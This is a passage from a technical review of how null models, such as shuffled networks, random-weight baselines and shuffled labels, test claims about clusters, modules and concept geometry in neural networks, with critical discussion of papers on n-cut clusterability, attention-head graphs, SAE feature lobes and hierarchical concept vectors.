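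Small, nearly disconnected groups of neurons also caused trouble in the trained networks. Some L2 networks had n-cuts near zero because the algorithm had split off such a group. Filan and colleagues retrained these networks until the n-cut was well above zero, since they felt that the low scores did not reflect the bulk of the network. This meant that they selected trained networks by the outcome they were measuring, while shuffled copies with very low scores stayed in the comparison. Their reason for retraining was reasonable, and discarding the lowest scores did not make the L2 networks look more clusterable, but it would have been better to use a score that ignores stray fragments for both the trained and the shuffled networks.

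### Clusters in networks that learned nothing meaningful

To check whether clusterability is simply a side effect of training, Filan and colleagues trained plain networks on 60,000 images of random pixels with random labels, which the networks could not learn. Before pruning, the n-cuts stayed in the range of untrained networks. After pruning, they nearly matched those of the shuffled copies (9.34 against 9.33 without dropout), and none of the 20 networks passed the test. Training for 1,000 rounds instead of 20 made no difference.

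With only 3,000 random images, all ten networks trained without dropout memorised the labels and had lower n-cuts than every shuffle. Their n-cuts averaged 8.75, against 9.15 for the shuffles, which is about the same gap as for networks trained on digits. Training alone therefore does not explain clusterability, which appeared only when a network fitted its data. The memorised images had no categories or parts for a cluster to represent, so passing the test is not evidence that a network's clusters correspond to anything meaningful in its task.

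### Convolutional and ImageNet networks

Convolutional networks gave much weaker results. Of the 80 small ones, trained on digits or clothing, 13 had a lower n-cut than all their shuffles. Ten of the 13 were trained with L2, and none were pruned, so pruning had no such benefit here. Of the 50 VGG networks trained on CIFAR-10, ten passed the same test, and nine of those used both dropout and pruning.

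Filan and colleagues also took six networks that other researchers had trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and compared each with 100 shuffles. Five had a lower n-cut than every shuffle, and the sixth, Inception-V3, had p = 0.02. Because n-cut hardly varies between shuffles of such a large network, even a tiny difference can be highly significant. ResNet-50's n-cut of 4.125 is about 60 standard deviations below the shuffled average of 4.185, but the chance that a connection leaves its cluster is 34.4%, compared with 34.9% in the shuffled networks.

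Inception-V3 has the lowest n-cut of the six networks, 2.91, which Filan and colleagues attribute to its modular architecture. The shuffled copies keep that architecture and score 2.94, so almost all of the network's absolute clusterability comes from the architecture. A later paper listed by the research training programme MATS found pretrained models "highly unclusterable" and trained its own models to form separate clusters instead. This need not conflict with the ImageNet results, because a network can be more clusterable than its shuffled copies while much of its connection weight still runs between clusters.

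### Networks trained to have clusters

In another experiment in the 2021 paper, Filan and colleagues randomly gave each hidden neuron one of ten tags before training, then strengthened the weights between neurons with the same tag and weakened the others. After training and pruning, the digit networks had an average n-cut of 5.75, compared with 9.20 for their shuffled copies. A connection left its cluster 48% of the time, compared with 74% in an ordinary pruned network. The ordinary networks are therefore much closer to their shuffled copies than to networks that started with groups.

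The second experiment trained networks with a penalty for being hard to divide. In small unpruned networks, the penalty made division easier, reducing the n-cut from 10.02 to 8.93, but the shuffled copies averaged 8.14 and only one network in ten passed the test. The penalty had evidently changed the mix of weights as well as their arrangement, and the shuffled copies kept the new mix.

A failed test is also ambiguous because the score may not distinguish between two extreme cases. *Neural Sculpting* (2023), which searches pruned networks for hierarchies of sub-tasks, considers a network whose units all belong in a single cluster and one where every unit is its own cluster. Both can closely resemble the randomly shuffled graphs they are compared with.

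### Do separable tasks produce separate clusters?

Filan and colleagues suspected that clusters form when parts of a network compute different things independently. They tested this with "halves" datasets, in which two narrow digit images sit side by side. In one version, both halves show the same digit and the network has to name it. In the other, the digits are unrelated and the network has to give the last digit of their sum. For the sum, a network could use separate neurons for each half and combine the results at the end.

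The prediction was that the sum networks would be more clusterable. After pruning, they had an n-cut of 8.46 against 9.18 for their shuffles, a much larger gap than for the same-digit networks (8.92 against 9.04). The clothing version gave a weaker result, with gaps of 0.41 for the sum networks and 0.35 for the same-image networks, and the sum networks had a higher n-cut than the same-image networks. Across both versions, before and after pruning, all 20 sum networks passed the test, as did 13 of the 20 same-image networks. This supports the prediction only for relative clusterability. The n-cut also does not show which neurons are in which cluster. Checking whether the left and right pixels fall into different clusters would be a more direct test.

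Other datasets did not fit the theory. When convolutional networks received the two images in separate colour channels, none of the pruned sum networks passed. Filan and colleagues also mixed digits with images of vertical lines to be counted. If different regions of a network specialised in different kinds of input, the mixture should have produced lower n-cuts than either dataset alone. The two mixtures they tried gave n-cuts of 7.96 and 8.26, between 7.36 for lines alone and 8.88 for digits alone. Filan's doctoral thesis, *Structure and Representation in Neural Networks* (2024), which includes this work, calls the dataset results ambiguous and "not predicted by any simple theory".

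Noise may be part of the explanation. *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* (2025) describes networks trained on a task with separable inputs while random noise disturbed each neuron. When the noise was constant in size, the networks learned dense connections without groups, so a separable task was not enough to produce clusters in this setting. Four clear clusters appeared in the weights only when the noise grew with a neuron's activity.

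Filan divides modularity into structural separation and functional specialisation. The n-cut measures only separation.

### What a shuffle keeps

Rejecting a null model shows only that the network differs from its shuffled copies in some way that affects the score. The explanations this excludes depend on what the shuffle preserves. Rearranging all the weights in a layer preserves the layer's size and its exact set of weights, including the zeros, so it excludes sparsity and a few unusually large weights as explanations. But if some neurons in the trained network have much more total connection weight than others, the shuffled copies mostly lose that difference. This unevenness could give the trained network a lower n-cut even if its neurons don't form groups.

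Filan and colleagues also tried a stricter shuffle on representative pruned networks, rearranging only the non-zero weights. The connections that survived pruning stay in place and only their strengths change. Each neuron keeps the same number of connections, but their total weight can change. The trained networks still had lower n-cuts than these shuffled copies, so the placement of strong and weak weights matters too. The copies had lower n-cuts than fully shuffled networks, especially with dropout, so pruning had left wiring that was easier to divide.

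An example from outside clustering shows how much the choice of null model can matter. Dhiman (2026), in *Topological Sensitivity in Connectome-Constrained Neural Networks*, trained a network to detect the direction of motion, using the wiring of the fruit fly's visual system, which has 45,669 nodes and about 1.5 million connections. This network was compared with a random graph that had the same number of connections. When both started from weights already trained on the fly's wiring, the fly network's error after five training steps was 0.514, against 0.698 for the random graph, and its average activity was about a third as high. Starting both from the same random procedure removed the difference in error. The small difference in activity that remained disappeared when the random graph also kept each node's number of incoming and outgoing connections.

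The stricter graph in that study has its own weakness. Dhiman made it with 250,000 swaps, each exchanging the endpoints of two connections. With 1.5 million connections, about 72% would never have moved. A copy that keeps most of the original wiring is likely to behave like the original whether or not the wiring matters, so a shuffle has to run long enough to destroy the structure it is supposed to remove.

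### Graphs of attention heads

In *Transformer Connectomics*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) apply this approach to attention heads, using methods borrowed from brain imaging. They build two graphs in which each head is a node. The structural graph uses only the weights. To measure the connection between an earlier head and a later one, they multiply the matrix for what the earlier head writes by the matrices for what the later head reads, and use the size of the products as the connection strength. For the functional graph, they record the size of each head's output at every token (a word or part of a word) in a long text and correlate these series between heads. In their main version, they first remove variation that follows the overall size of the signal the heads share. They then run Louvain on the positive correlations.

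The paper defines four null models, each with 10,000 random copies, so the smallest possible p-value is about 0.0001.

| Null model | What it keeps | What it breaks | What rejecting it would show | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phase-randomised activity | The pattern of slow and fast variation in each head's activity | The timing between heads | Heads are active together more than chance predicts | None |
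| Degree-preserving rewiring | Each head's number of connections | Which heads they join | Groups exist beyond what well-connected heads explain | None |
| Permuted head indices | The layers and the shape of the graph | Which head has which place in the graph | Connections match a known property of the heads | Related tests on Llama pass |
| Permuted circuit labels | The clusters and the number of heads in each role | Which head has which role | Clusters match the known roles | All four tests on GPT-2 pass |

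In Llama-3.1-8B, each set of four heads shares some weights by design, so heads in the same set should behave alike. Li and colleagues found that the average strength of correlation was 0.360 within sets and 0.176 between sets in the same layer. On average, 79.5% of a set's heads fell into the same Louvain cluster, against 68.5% when heads were randomly reassigned to sets. The method can therefore detect a similarity that the designers built in, but the 79.5% figure would look much more impressive without the shuffled comparison, because the chance level is high.

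Permuting the head indices within each layer only renames the nodes, so the graph keeps the same clusters and the same modularity. The permutation therefore could not have shown that the clusters are real. It can only test whether the graph matches something else known about the heads.

For GPT-2 Small, Li and colleagues compared their clusters with a published circuit of 26 heads in seven roles. These heads complete sentences such as "When Ann and Bob went out, Bob gave the keys to" with the right name. The normalised mutual information between clusters and roles was 0.41 for the simpler measure of activity and 0.37 for the main one, compared with about 0.17 when the roles were shuffled among the 26 heads. Purity, the share of heads that fall in the main cluster for their role, was 0.85 and 0.81 for the same two measures, compared with about 0.66 for shuffled roles. All four p-values were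 0.006 or lower.

This shuffle does not rule out depth as a simpler explanation for the match between clusters and roles. Heads with the same role in the published circuit mostly sit at similar depths. For example, counting from layer 0, the induction heads are in layers 5 and 6, and all three kinds of name-mover head are in layers 9 to 11. If we ignore the heads' activity and sort all 26 into the first, middle and last four layers, the normalised mutual information is 0.57 and the purity is 0.88, both higher than for the Louvain clusters. Li and colleagues also find strong correlations between heads in the same layer, so the clusters could match the roles partly because both follow depth. Shuffling the roles only among heads at similar depths would be a fairer test.

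Only the two null models without reported results examine the functional graph itself rather than its match with outside labels. Degree-preserving rewiring is the more informative of the two. The functional graph of GPT-2 has a modularity of 0.176, against 0.008 for a copy with random weights, so training clearly changes the graph. But without the rewired graphs we can't tell whether 0.176 is more than the heads' uneven connections would produce. Even if it were higher than the modularity of the rewired graphs, the difference would need careful interpretation, because correlations tend to form triangles (two heads that both follow a third will usually correlate with each other), and rewiring destroys these triangles as well as any clusters.

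### 141 modules in a single-cell model

Kendiukhov (2026), in *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*, applies community detection to SAE features. Geneformer is a model trained on gene activity in about 30 million cells, and each position in its input stands for a gene. Kendiukhov trained a separate SAE with 4,608 features on each of its 18 layers, then connected features that tend to be active at the same positions. The measure was pointwise mutual information:

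PMI(i, j) = log₂ [P(i, j) / (P(i) P(j))]

P(i) is the share of positions where feature i is active, and P(i, j) is the share where features i and j are both active. The Leiden algorithm, run at a single resolution, divided each layer's features into 6 to 12 modules. The total of 141 modules is the sum across 18 separate clusterings.

The study used a permutation null model only to decide which connections to keep, at p < 0.001, and did not compare the modules with those of a shuffled graph. The test on connections seems sound. The first layer has about 10.6 million pairs of features, so about 10,600 connections would pass by chance. The graph has 446,324, so nearly all of them reflect real co-activation. But this doesn't establish that the modules are real, as the example of the regular ring showed.

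Kendiukhov argues that the modules are "not a trivial result" because random co-activation would produce an undifferentiated graph. This is a prediction about what a shuffle test would find, and Leiden would partition an undifferentiated graph too. The high coverage is also weak evidence: 96% to 99.5% of features belong to a module, but Leiden assigns every node in the graph to a cluster. Kendiukhov acknowledges part of this problem when discussing features without a biological label, noting that with so few modules, sharing one with a labelled feature "may be nearly unavoidable".

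Other evidence in the atlas does not fill this gap. The directions of features in the same module are only 0.075 standard deviations more alike than those of features in different modules. Kendiukhov attributes this to the SAE, which makes nearly all its directions close to perpendicular. The modules have recognisable themes, such as cell division and immune signalling, and Kendiukhov treats a partial match between modules and biological labels as independent validation. But the labels come from the 20 genes that activate each feature most strongly, and the connections come from activity at the same gene positions, so features that respond to the same genes will tend to share both a label and a module.

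A shuffle test for these modules would rearrange the activations, rebuild the graph and run Leiden again. The simplest version would preserve how often each feature is active and how many features are active at each position. If the real graph had much higher modularity than the shuffled ones, the features would be grouped to some extent beyond chance. A stricter version would move each feature's activations only between positions that hold the same gene in different cells. Each feature would then keep its preferred genes, so higher modularity in the real graph would mean that the modules reflect more than a shared response to the same genes.

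## Comparison with random models and random directions

Shuffling a graph tests how its nodes are connected. Researchers also group features and concepts by their directions in a model's activation space. The usual null models for these groups are shuffled labels, random directions and networks with random weights.

### Lobes of SAE features

In *The Geometry of Concepts*, Li, Michaud and colleagues (2025) asked whether SAE features that are active in the same texts also have similar directions. They call groups of such features "lobes", after the regions of the brain. They used an SAE with about 16,000 features for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2b, a small language model from Google. On average, 41 features are active at a time.

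They ran 50,000 documents through the model, took up to 1,024 tokens from each and divided them into blocks of 256. Two features co-occur if both are active somewhere in the same block. Of the five measures of co-occurrence they tried, the phi coefficient gave the best results:

φ = (ad − bc) / √((a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d))

Here a is the number of blocks where both features are active, d is the number where neither is, and b and c are the numbers where only one or only the other is. Suppose two features are each active in 20 of 100 blocks, and both are active in 12. Then φ = (12 × 72 − 8 × 8)/1,600 = 0.5. If the features were unrelated, both would be active in about 4 blocks and φ would be close to 0.

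Spectral clustering on these values with k = 2 gave one lobe for code and mathematics and another for English text. With k = 3, the English lobe mostly split into one part for short messages and dialogue and another for scientific papers. The labels come from a separate run on 10,000 documents, which recorded which lobe had the largest share of active features in each block.

The clustering did not use the features' directions, so Li, Michaud and colleagues could test whether directions match the lobes. They did this in two ways:

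- They clustered the features again, this time by the cosine similarity of their directions, and measured the AMI between the two partitions. The null model randomly permuted the labels of the direction clusters. The real AMI was 954 standard deviations above the permuted ones.
- They trained a logistic regression on 80% of the features to predict a feature's lobe from its direction, and tested it on the other 20%. The null model replaced every direction with a random one. The real accuracy was 74 standard deviations higher.

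They conclude that "the lobes we see are real and not a statistical fluke". Both null models remove every connection between a feature's direction and its lobe, so rejecting them rules out only the hypothesis that direction and co-occurrence are completely unrelated.

### How much agreement 954 standard deviations implies

As with the shuffled ImageNet networks, an effect of many standard deviations can still be small. For 16,000 features in two equal lobes, one standard deviation of the permuted AMI is about 0.00006, so 954 standard deviations correspond to an AMI of only about 0.06. With ten equal lobes, the same number of standard deviations would correspond to an AMI of about 0.16.

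In the two-lobe case, an AMI of 0.06 means the two partitions agree on about 64% of the features, compared with 50% by chance. The number of standard deviations grows in proportion to the number of features, so an SAE with four times as many features would give about 3,800 standard deviations for the same agreement.

This kind of agreement can occur without separate lobes. Suppose that features lie on a smooth scale from code to prose, with most near the middle and no gap. If co-occurrence and direction each give an estimate of a feature's position on this scale, and the two estimates have a correlation of 0.44, cutting each set of estimates at its midpoint would produce two "lobes" that agree on 64% of features, again about 954 standard deviations above chance.

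A null model for testing whether the lobes are discrete would keep this smooth relationship and remove only the gaps. The analyst could generate artificial features whose positions vary continuously, cluster them in the same way as the real features, and count how many lie close to the boundary between lobes. If far fewer real features lay near the boundary, that would be evidence of a gap.

Showing that the lobes result from Gemma's training would require a different null model, such as an SAE trained on a copy of Gemma with random weights. That SAE might also have a code lobe whose features point in similar directions. In any network, features with similar directions tend to respond to similar activations. Li, Michaud and colleagues find that features with closer directions have higher phi coefficients, though the relationship is weaker in layer 0 than in layer 12. Words also have topics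 regardless of the network, so features for "import" and "return", which often occur in the same files, will often be active in the same blocks. Running the whole procedure on the random-weight SAE would show how much of the AMI comes from the text and the method.

The paper uses a somewhat stricter null model for the overall shape of the cloud of features. It compares the cloud's entropy, a measure of how spread out the features are, with that of a bell-shaped cloud that has the same spread as the real one in each direction. The paper defines "clustering entropy" as the amount by which the real cloud's entropy is lower. It describes the middle layers as especially clustered but also reports that their clustering entropy is lower, which by its own definition would make them less clustered. A clear shortfall in entropy would not establish clusters, since outliers or a skewed shape can also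 cause one.

At the smallest scale, Li, Michaud and colleagues looked for parallelograms such as man–woman–king–queen by clustering the differences between pairs of vectors with k-means. Their first search among SAE features found mostly noise. Clear clusters appeared in the model's own activations after they applied linear discriminant analysis (LDA), which finds the directions that best separate groups with known labels. But when there are more dimensions than examples, LDA can separate randomly labelled groups too. A fair null model would repeat the LDA with shuffled labels.

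### Categories as polytopes, hierarchies as right angles

Park, Choe and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, made a bolder claim about the arrangement of concepts, which led to a dispute about null models. Their starting point is the last step of a language model, which compares a vector for the context, λ(x), with a vector for each token, γ(y). The probability of token y is proportional to exp(λ(x) · γ(y)). The token vectors are called unembeddings, and Park and colleagues first "whiten" them:

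g(y) = Cov(γ)^(−1/2) × (γ(y) − average γ)

Whitening centres the vocabulary on zero and rescales it so that it has the same spread in every direction.

In their theory, adding the vector for "animal" to the context should make animal words more likely without favouring one kind of animal over another. They prove that, if such vectors exist, the step from the animal vector to the mammal vector is perpendicular to the animal vector. They represent a category with several values as a polytope, a solid with one value at each corner. For example, mammal, bird, reptile and fish form a tetrahedron.

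Park and colleagues tested this on Gemma-2B, whose unembeddings have 2,048 dimensions. They took their categories from WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a hierarchy of meanings, and kept the 593 noun categories and 364 verb categories with at least 50 words in Gemma's vocabulary. They estimated a vector for each category with a variant of LDA. The cosine between a parent category's vector and the vector from parent to child was close to 0, as predicted. Results for Llama-3-8B were similar.

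They also tested how adding the difference between the animal and plant vectors affects the output. It raised the log-odds of animal words over plant words by 5.13 on average, and changed the log-odds of reptile words over mammal words by only −0.06. However, they tested the vectors on the same words they had fitted them to, and their variant of LDA favours directions along which all the words in a category have similar values. The fitting itself therefore pushes the second number towards zero, and repeating the calculation on shuffled unembeddings would show how much.

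### The objection from high dimensions

Golechha and colleagues objected in 2024 that random concepts show the same geometry. They ran the published code on categories made of unrelated words, and then on unembeddings from an untrained model. Both times, the plots again showed right angles and polytopes. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), which reviews research on concepts as directions, says their observation about random concepts weakened the evidence from right angles.

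Four points form a tetrahedron, a simple polytope, unless they lie in one plane, and in 2,048 dimensions random points almost never do. Any four categories will therefore form a tetrahedron, even unrelated ones. Park and colleagues note that their definition also covers unnatural categories such as {dog, sandwich, running}. Finding a polytope is thus no evidence about a model. It is more informative to check whether each category's words gather near its corner.

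The argument about right angles relies on random directions in many dimensions being nearly perpendicular. In 2,048 dimensions, the cosine between two random directions has a standard deviation of 1/√2,048, or about 0.02. Whitening brings token vectors closer to being perpendicular to each other.

Nearly perpendicular token vectors are enough to produce the predicted hierarchy. Suppose four tokens have perpendicular vectors e₁, e₂, e₃ and e₄ of length 1, and we declare arbitrarily that all four are "blue" and the first two are "navy". Using averages as concept vectors,

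blue = (e₁ + e₂ + e₃ + e₄)/4 and navy = (e₁ + e₂)/2

The dot products of navy with blue and of blue with itself are both 1/4, so the dot product of (navy − blue) with blue is exactly 0. This result depends only on the fact that every "navy" token is also a "blue" one.

One of the critics' examples was less convincing. They plotted words for joy and sadness and argued that the two looked perpendicular, although opposites should point in opposite directions. One of the original paper's authors replied that the plot did not use an estimated vector for joy. When that vector was used, the cosine between joy and sadness was 0.22, ten times the typical size for random directions.

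### Three controls

Park and colleagues added three controls in a revised version of the paper. The first replaced each category's parent with a randomly chosen category. The second kept the real hierarchy but shuffled the unembeddings among the words, so that "mammal" words were still a subset of "animal" words but their vectors were unrelated to their meaning. The third estimated each category's vector from a separate random 70% of its words, so the child's sample was no longer a subset of the parent's.

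The last column of the table gives the cosine we would expect if the token vectors were random. We assume that concept vectors are averages, that the vectors for the random parent are equally long, and that a child has half as many words as its parent.

| Comparison | Measured cosine | Expected from random vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Real parent, all words | near 0 | 0 |
| Real parent, 70% samples | near 0 | −0.24 |
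| Shuffled words, all words | near 0 | 0 |
| Shuffled words, 70% samples | about −0.2 | −0.24 |
| Random parent | far from 0 | −0.71 |

High-dimensional geometry predicts the random-parent result, which Park and colleagues take as evidence that the right angles are not just a by-product of high dimensions. If the child's vector c and the random parent's vector r are perpendicular, the dot product of (c − r) with r is −|r|², which can't be near 0. For vectors of equal length, the cosine is −1/√2, or about −0.71. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* makes the same criticism, that the contrast arises largely because the random vector has a length above zero.

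The second control confirms part of the objection, because a hierarchy of meaningless categories gives right angles when the analyst uses all the words. Park and colleagues acknowledge this result and derive it in an appendix.

Only the control that combines shuffling and sampling separates real categories from meaningless ones. With random vectors, the average over a sample of words is entirely noise specific to those words. The child's sample contains only some of the same words, so its vector lacks much of that noise, and the cosine falls below 0. In the real model, the cosine stays near 0, which suggests that the words in a real category share a component large enough to outweigh the noise.

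### What remains of the hierarchy result

A simpler test gives the best evidence for this common component. Park and colleagues estimated each category's vector from 70% of its words, then measured how far the remaining 30% pointed along it, scaled so that the theory predicts a value of 1. The held-out words scored close to 1 and random words close to 0. After shuffling, the held-out words also scored close to 0. Sibling categories such as mammals and birds had similar vectors in the real model but not after shuffling. So the unembeddings reflect WordNet's categories in a way that a random arrangement of words would not.

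The right angles add less evidence, because they follow partly from how the vectors are defined. Suppose "animal" divides completely into mammals, birds and other groups, and each vector is the average of its words. The animal vector is then the average of the group vectors, weighted by size. With the same weights, the differences between the group vectors and the animal vector cancel out, so their dot products with the animal vector must average 0. Some groups could still have been well above 0 and others well below, so it is informative that each cosine is small. But a fairer control would replace "mammal" with a random selection of animals. Their average would differ from the animal vector mainly by noise, which is nearly perpendicular to almost any vector. This fake category would probably pass the test too, and if it did, the right angles would not distinguish mammals from an arbitrary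 set of animals.

The result also depends on whitening. When Park and colleagues centred the unembeddings but did not whiten them, the right angles disappeared. Their theory gives a reason for whitening, but the geometry then depends on both the model and the choice of how to measure angles.

Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, compared the result with a model based only on how often words appear near each other. They found that co-occurrence falls off roughly exponentially with the distance between words in WordNet. They built artificial word vectors from a fitted exponential curve, and these vectors also passed Park and colleagues' test, with cosines close to 0 for real parents.

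Their theory also predicts that the main directions of variation divide a hierarchy from coarse to fine, for example separating plants from animals before separating birds from fish. Gemma's unembeddings match this prediction much better than the same vectors with shuffled labels do. Nava and Wyart therefore consider the hierarchical geometry real and robust, but not evidence that the model has a special mechanism for hierarchies. Explaining the geometry by the statistics of words does not make it an artefact, because a model has to learn those statistics somehow.

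The pattern does not extend to every hierarchy. *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* (Gangloff, 2026) studied mathematical concepts, where every group is a monoid and every metric space is a topological space. With Park and colleagues' estimator, the cosine was between −0.67 and −0.68 for true parents and −0.70 for random ones. These values are close to the −0.71 that unrelated vectors would give. This isn't a direct replication, because the concepts often have names of several tokens and their vectors come from whole texts.

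Gangloff also built concept vectors with a more common method, averaging a model's activations over texts about each concept and subtracting the average over all concepts. These vectors reflected how close two concepts are in the hierarchy, but not which one includes the other. Vectors made only from counts of words and word pairs in the same texts reflected closeness equally well or better. After Gangloff removed what the word counts could explain, the activation vectors no longer reflected closeness. Word counts are a more demanding null model than random vectors because they preserve the topics of the texts. A cluster of concept vectors that also appears in the word counts may reflect the texts more than the network.

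### Features from networks with random weights

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested whether SAE features look meaningful even when the network has learned nothing. They used Pythia, a family of open language models, in sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained SAEs on five versions of each model:

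- the ordinary trained model
- a copy with every weight matrix replaced by random numbers with the same mean and variance
- a similar copy that keeps the trained embeddings and unembeddings, the vectors for tokens at the input and output
- the model as it was before training began
- a control in which the trained model receives a new random vector for each occurrence of a token, so that the same word never looks the same twice

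For each SAE, they sampled 100 features. The language model Llama-3.1-70B wrote a description of each feature from texts where the feature was active. In a test called fuzzing, the model then received texts with certain tokens marked and used the description to judge whether the marks were in the right places. The score is the chance that it rates a correctly marked example above an incorrectly marked one, so guessing gives 0.5.

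In the largest model, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the control's scores were close to 0.5. The gap between the trained and randomised versions was wider in small models. This fits an earlier result by Bricken and colleagues, who found that such scores separated trained from random single-layer transformers. The trained and randomised versions were also closer to each other than to the control on measures of how well the SAE reconstructs the activations.

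A network with random weights can have describable features because its input already has structure. A given word usually enters the network as the same vector, and random layers scramble that vector without erasing it. An SAE can therefore find a feature for "Tuesday" that is easy to describe and predict. In the control, words no longer enter as consistent vectors, and the scores fall to chance. In small artificial examples, Heap and colleagues found signs that random layers both preserve and amplify sparse structure in their input, but they leave open which effect explains their results.

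They found a clearer difference in how widely a feature's activity was spread over different tokens, which they measured using entropy. A feature that responds to only one token has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that responds equally to eight tokens has 3 bits. In the trained models, entropy rose in later layers. In the randomised models, entropy was usually lower and did not rise in the same way, so their features mostly kept responding to only one or a few tokens.

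The latest version of the paper, which has a new title, concludes only that a high average score on the metrics does not show that SAEs have found learned features in a trained model. Heap and colleagues do not claim that SAEs fail to find such features. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) likewise reports high scores for SAEs trained on a random GPT-2, though the features these SAEs found did not recur with new seeds.

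These results concern single features, but they also matter for clusters. If features in a random network respond to individual words, features for words on the same topic will tend to be active in the same texts. Clustering by co-occurrence could then produce groups such as "programming" or "days of the week", with labels that fit well, even though the network was never trained. A fitting label is therefore weak evidence that a network has learned the group.

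What a comparison with a random network tests depends on which weights are randomised. Randomising every weight tests whether anything learned contributes to the clusters. Keeping the trained embeddings and randomising the other weights tests whether the trained layers add anything to what the token vectors already contain. For the lobes in layer 12 of Gemma, the second test would be stricter, because trained token vectors may already separate code from prose.

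### The dead salmon test

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found parts of its brain that appeared to respond to the emotions in the pictures. The researchers had tested many locations without correcting for the number of tests, so some passed by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that several methods for interpreting neural networks have a similar problem, because they produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights.

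The paper proposes a general test in which the analyst chooses a statistic T that measures how well an explanation fits, such as the accuracy of a probe (a simple model that predicts some property from activations). The analyst applies the same method to a set of null models and calculates a p-value from their scores as for shuffled networks, so the lowest possible p-value with 20 null models is 0.048. The test differs from the shuffled-network one in its null models, which can be networks with entirely random weights, networks with only some layers randomised, randomly rotated activations, shuffled labels, or checkpoints saved partway through training.

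A rotation is unsuitable for testing clusters of inputs, because it leaves every distance and angle between inputs unchanged. K-means would find the same clusters, apart from variation between runs. The null models would therefore all score the same as the real one, giving p = 1 even if the clusters were genuine. A rotation can still be useful for testing clusters of neurons, because it mixes the activity of different neurons.

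The paper tries the test on probes rather than clusters, with 100 random networks in each case. Probes on every layer of BERT, an older language model, predicted whether film reviews were positive or negative better than chance, but none did significantly better than probes on the random networks. For parts of speech, such as noun or verb, only probes on the middle layers did significantly better. The paper cautions that the other layers may still contain this information, since much of it is already in the token vectors and survives passing through random layers.

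The third experiment used the small model Pythia-160m to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names. The random networks kept the trained token vectors, which alone explained about 45% of the variation in location. Passing these vectors through random layers reduced this to about 38%. The trained model's last layers did better than the random ones by about 25 standard deviations. Comparing the last layer only with guessing would have attributed to the model's layers geographic information that was already in its token vectors.

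For the lobes in Gemma, T could be the AMI between co-occurrence clusters and direction clusters. Each null model would need its own SAE, so reaching p = 0.048 would require training 20 SAEs. The paper points out that many null models take no more compute than a single run of the network, but this doesn't apply when the clustered items come from an SAE.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes four ways in which an explanation can fail, each of which has a counterpart in clustering:

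- Estimation error: the result varies with the sample, seed or settings, or the analyst has not corrected for the number of tests. An example is a cluster that appears in only one run.
- Misspecification: even the best explanation of the chosen kind fits badly. This happens when an analyst divides a smooth continuum into separate groups.
- Non-identifiability: several incompatible explanations fit equally well, as with the many partitions that have nearly the same modularity.
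- Mismatch between measurement and claim: the analyst measures one thing and draws a conclusion about another, for instance by treating features that are active together as a unit that the network uses.

According to the paper, standard statistical practice deals with estimation error, and null models deal with much of the mismatch between measurement and claim. The paper describes non-identifiability as the deeper problem and warns that eliminating dead-salmon results is "a low bar".

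For example, arbitrary arcs of a circle could pass the test as clusters. Suppose a trained model arranges the weekdays in a circle and 100 random networks do not. If T measures how closely the points gather around four cluster centres, the trained model could easily score better than all 100, giving p ≈ 0.01. This would be good evidence that training produced some structure, but any rotation of the arcs would pass too. In such cases, the paper recommends reporting the whole set of explanations that fit, which here means reporting the circle and leaving out the four clusters.

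## Changing the similarity measure, the algorithm and the number of clusters

A null model changes the network but keeps the analysis the same. Analysts can also keep the trained network fixed and change the similarity measure, the algorithm, the number of clusters or the settings of a map. If the clusters then change a lot, their meaning depends on those choices as well as on the network.

### Eight ways to compare two neurons

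Lange and colleagues compared similarity measures. They trained 270 small networks on handwritten digits, nine for each of 30 settings of dropout, L1 or L2 regularization. Each network had two hidden layers of 64 neurons. They discarded the 21 networks with accuracy below 80%, which left 249, and also analysed 500 untrained networks.

They started from four formulas for the similarity of neurons i and j, each averaged over K test images:

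- Covariance: |Σ (hᵢ − h̄ᵢ)(hⱼ − h̄ⱼ)| / (K − 1), where h is a neuron's activation and h̄ its average.
- Input sensitivity: |Σ gᵢ · gⱼ| / K, where gᵢ lists how much neuron i would change with each pixel.
- Output sensitivity: |Σ oᵢ · oⱼ| / K, where oᵢ lists how much each of the ten output scores would change with neuron i.
- Loss Hessian: |Σ ∂²L/∂hᵢ∂hⱼ| / K, where L is the network's error.

Covariance and input sensitivity are "upstream" measures because they depend on how images drive the neurons, while output sensitivity and the Hessian are "downstream" because they depend on how the neurons affect the output or the error. Each formula also has a normalised version, which divides by √(SᵢᵢSⱼⱼ) so that a few highly variable neurons don't dominate. For each of the resulting eight measures, Lange and colleagues searched for the partition of each layer with the highest modularity, Q.

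They then compared the partitions of the same layer in the same network, so any disagreement came from the measure. On average, upstream measures produced fairly similar partitions, as did downstream measures, but the partitions from the two families had little in common. Normalising usually made little difference.

Suppose two neurons both respond to a closed loop in the image, but one raises the score for "6" and the other raises the score for "9". Upstream measures would group them together, while downstream measures could separate them. Both partitions would be correct, but the label "loop detectors" would fit only the upstream cluster.

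Some results differed from the averages. With weak regularisation, even the upstream measures agreed little with one another. With strong L1 or L2, the downstream clusters depended more on normalisation. Strong L1 also produced moderate agreement between upstream and downstream clusters, but only for the unnormalised downstream measures.

### Agreement without training

Much of the agreement among downstream measures was already present in the untrained networks, so it is not evidence that training produced modules. The formulas themselves suggest a reason. Within small regions, the output scores of these networks are linear functions of the hidden activations. If J is the matrix of their derivatives, output sensitivity for one image is JᵀJ. With cross-entropy, the usual error for classification, the Hessian is

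Jᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)J

where p holds the predicted probabilities of the ten digits. In an untrained network, each probability is about 0.1, so the middle factor does little more than divide by ten and subtract an average over the outputs. The two downstream measures are then almost the same formula.

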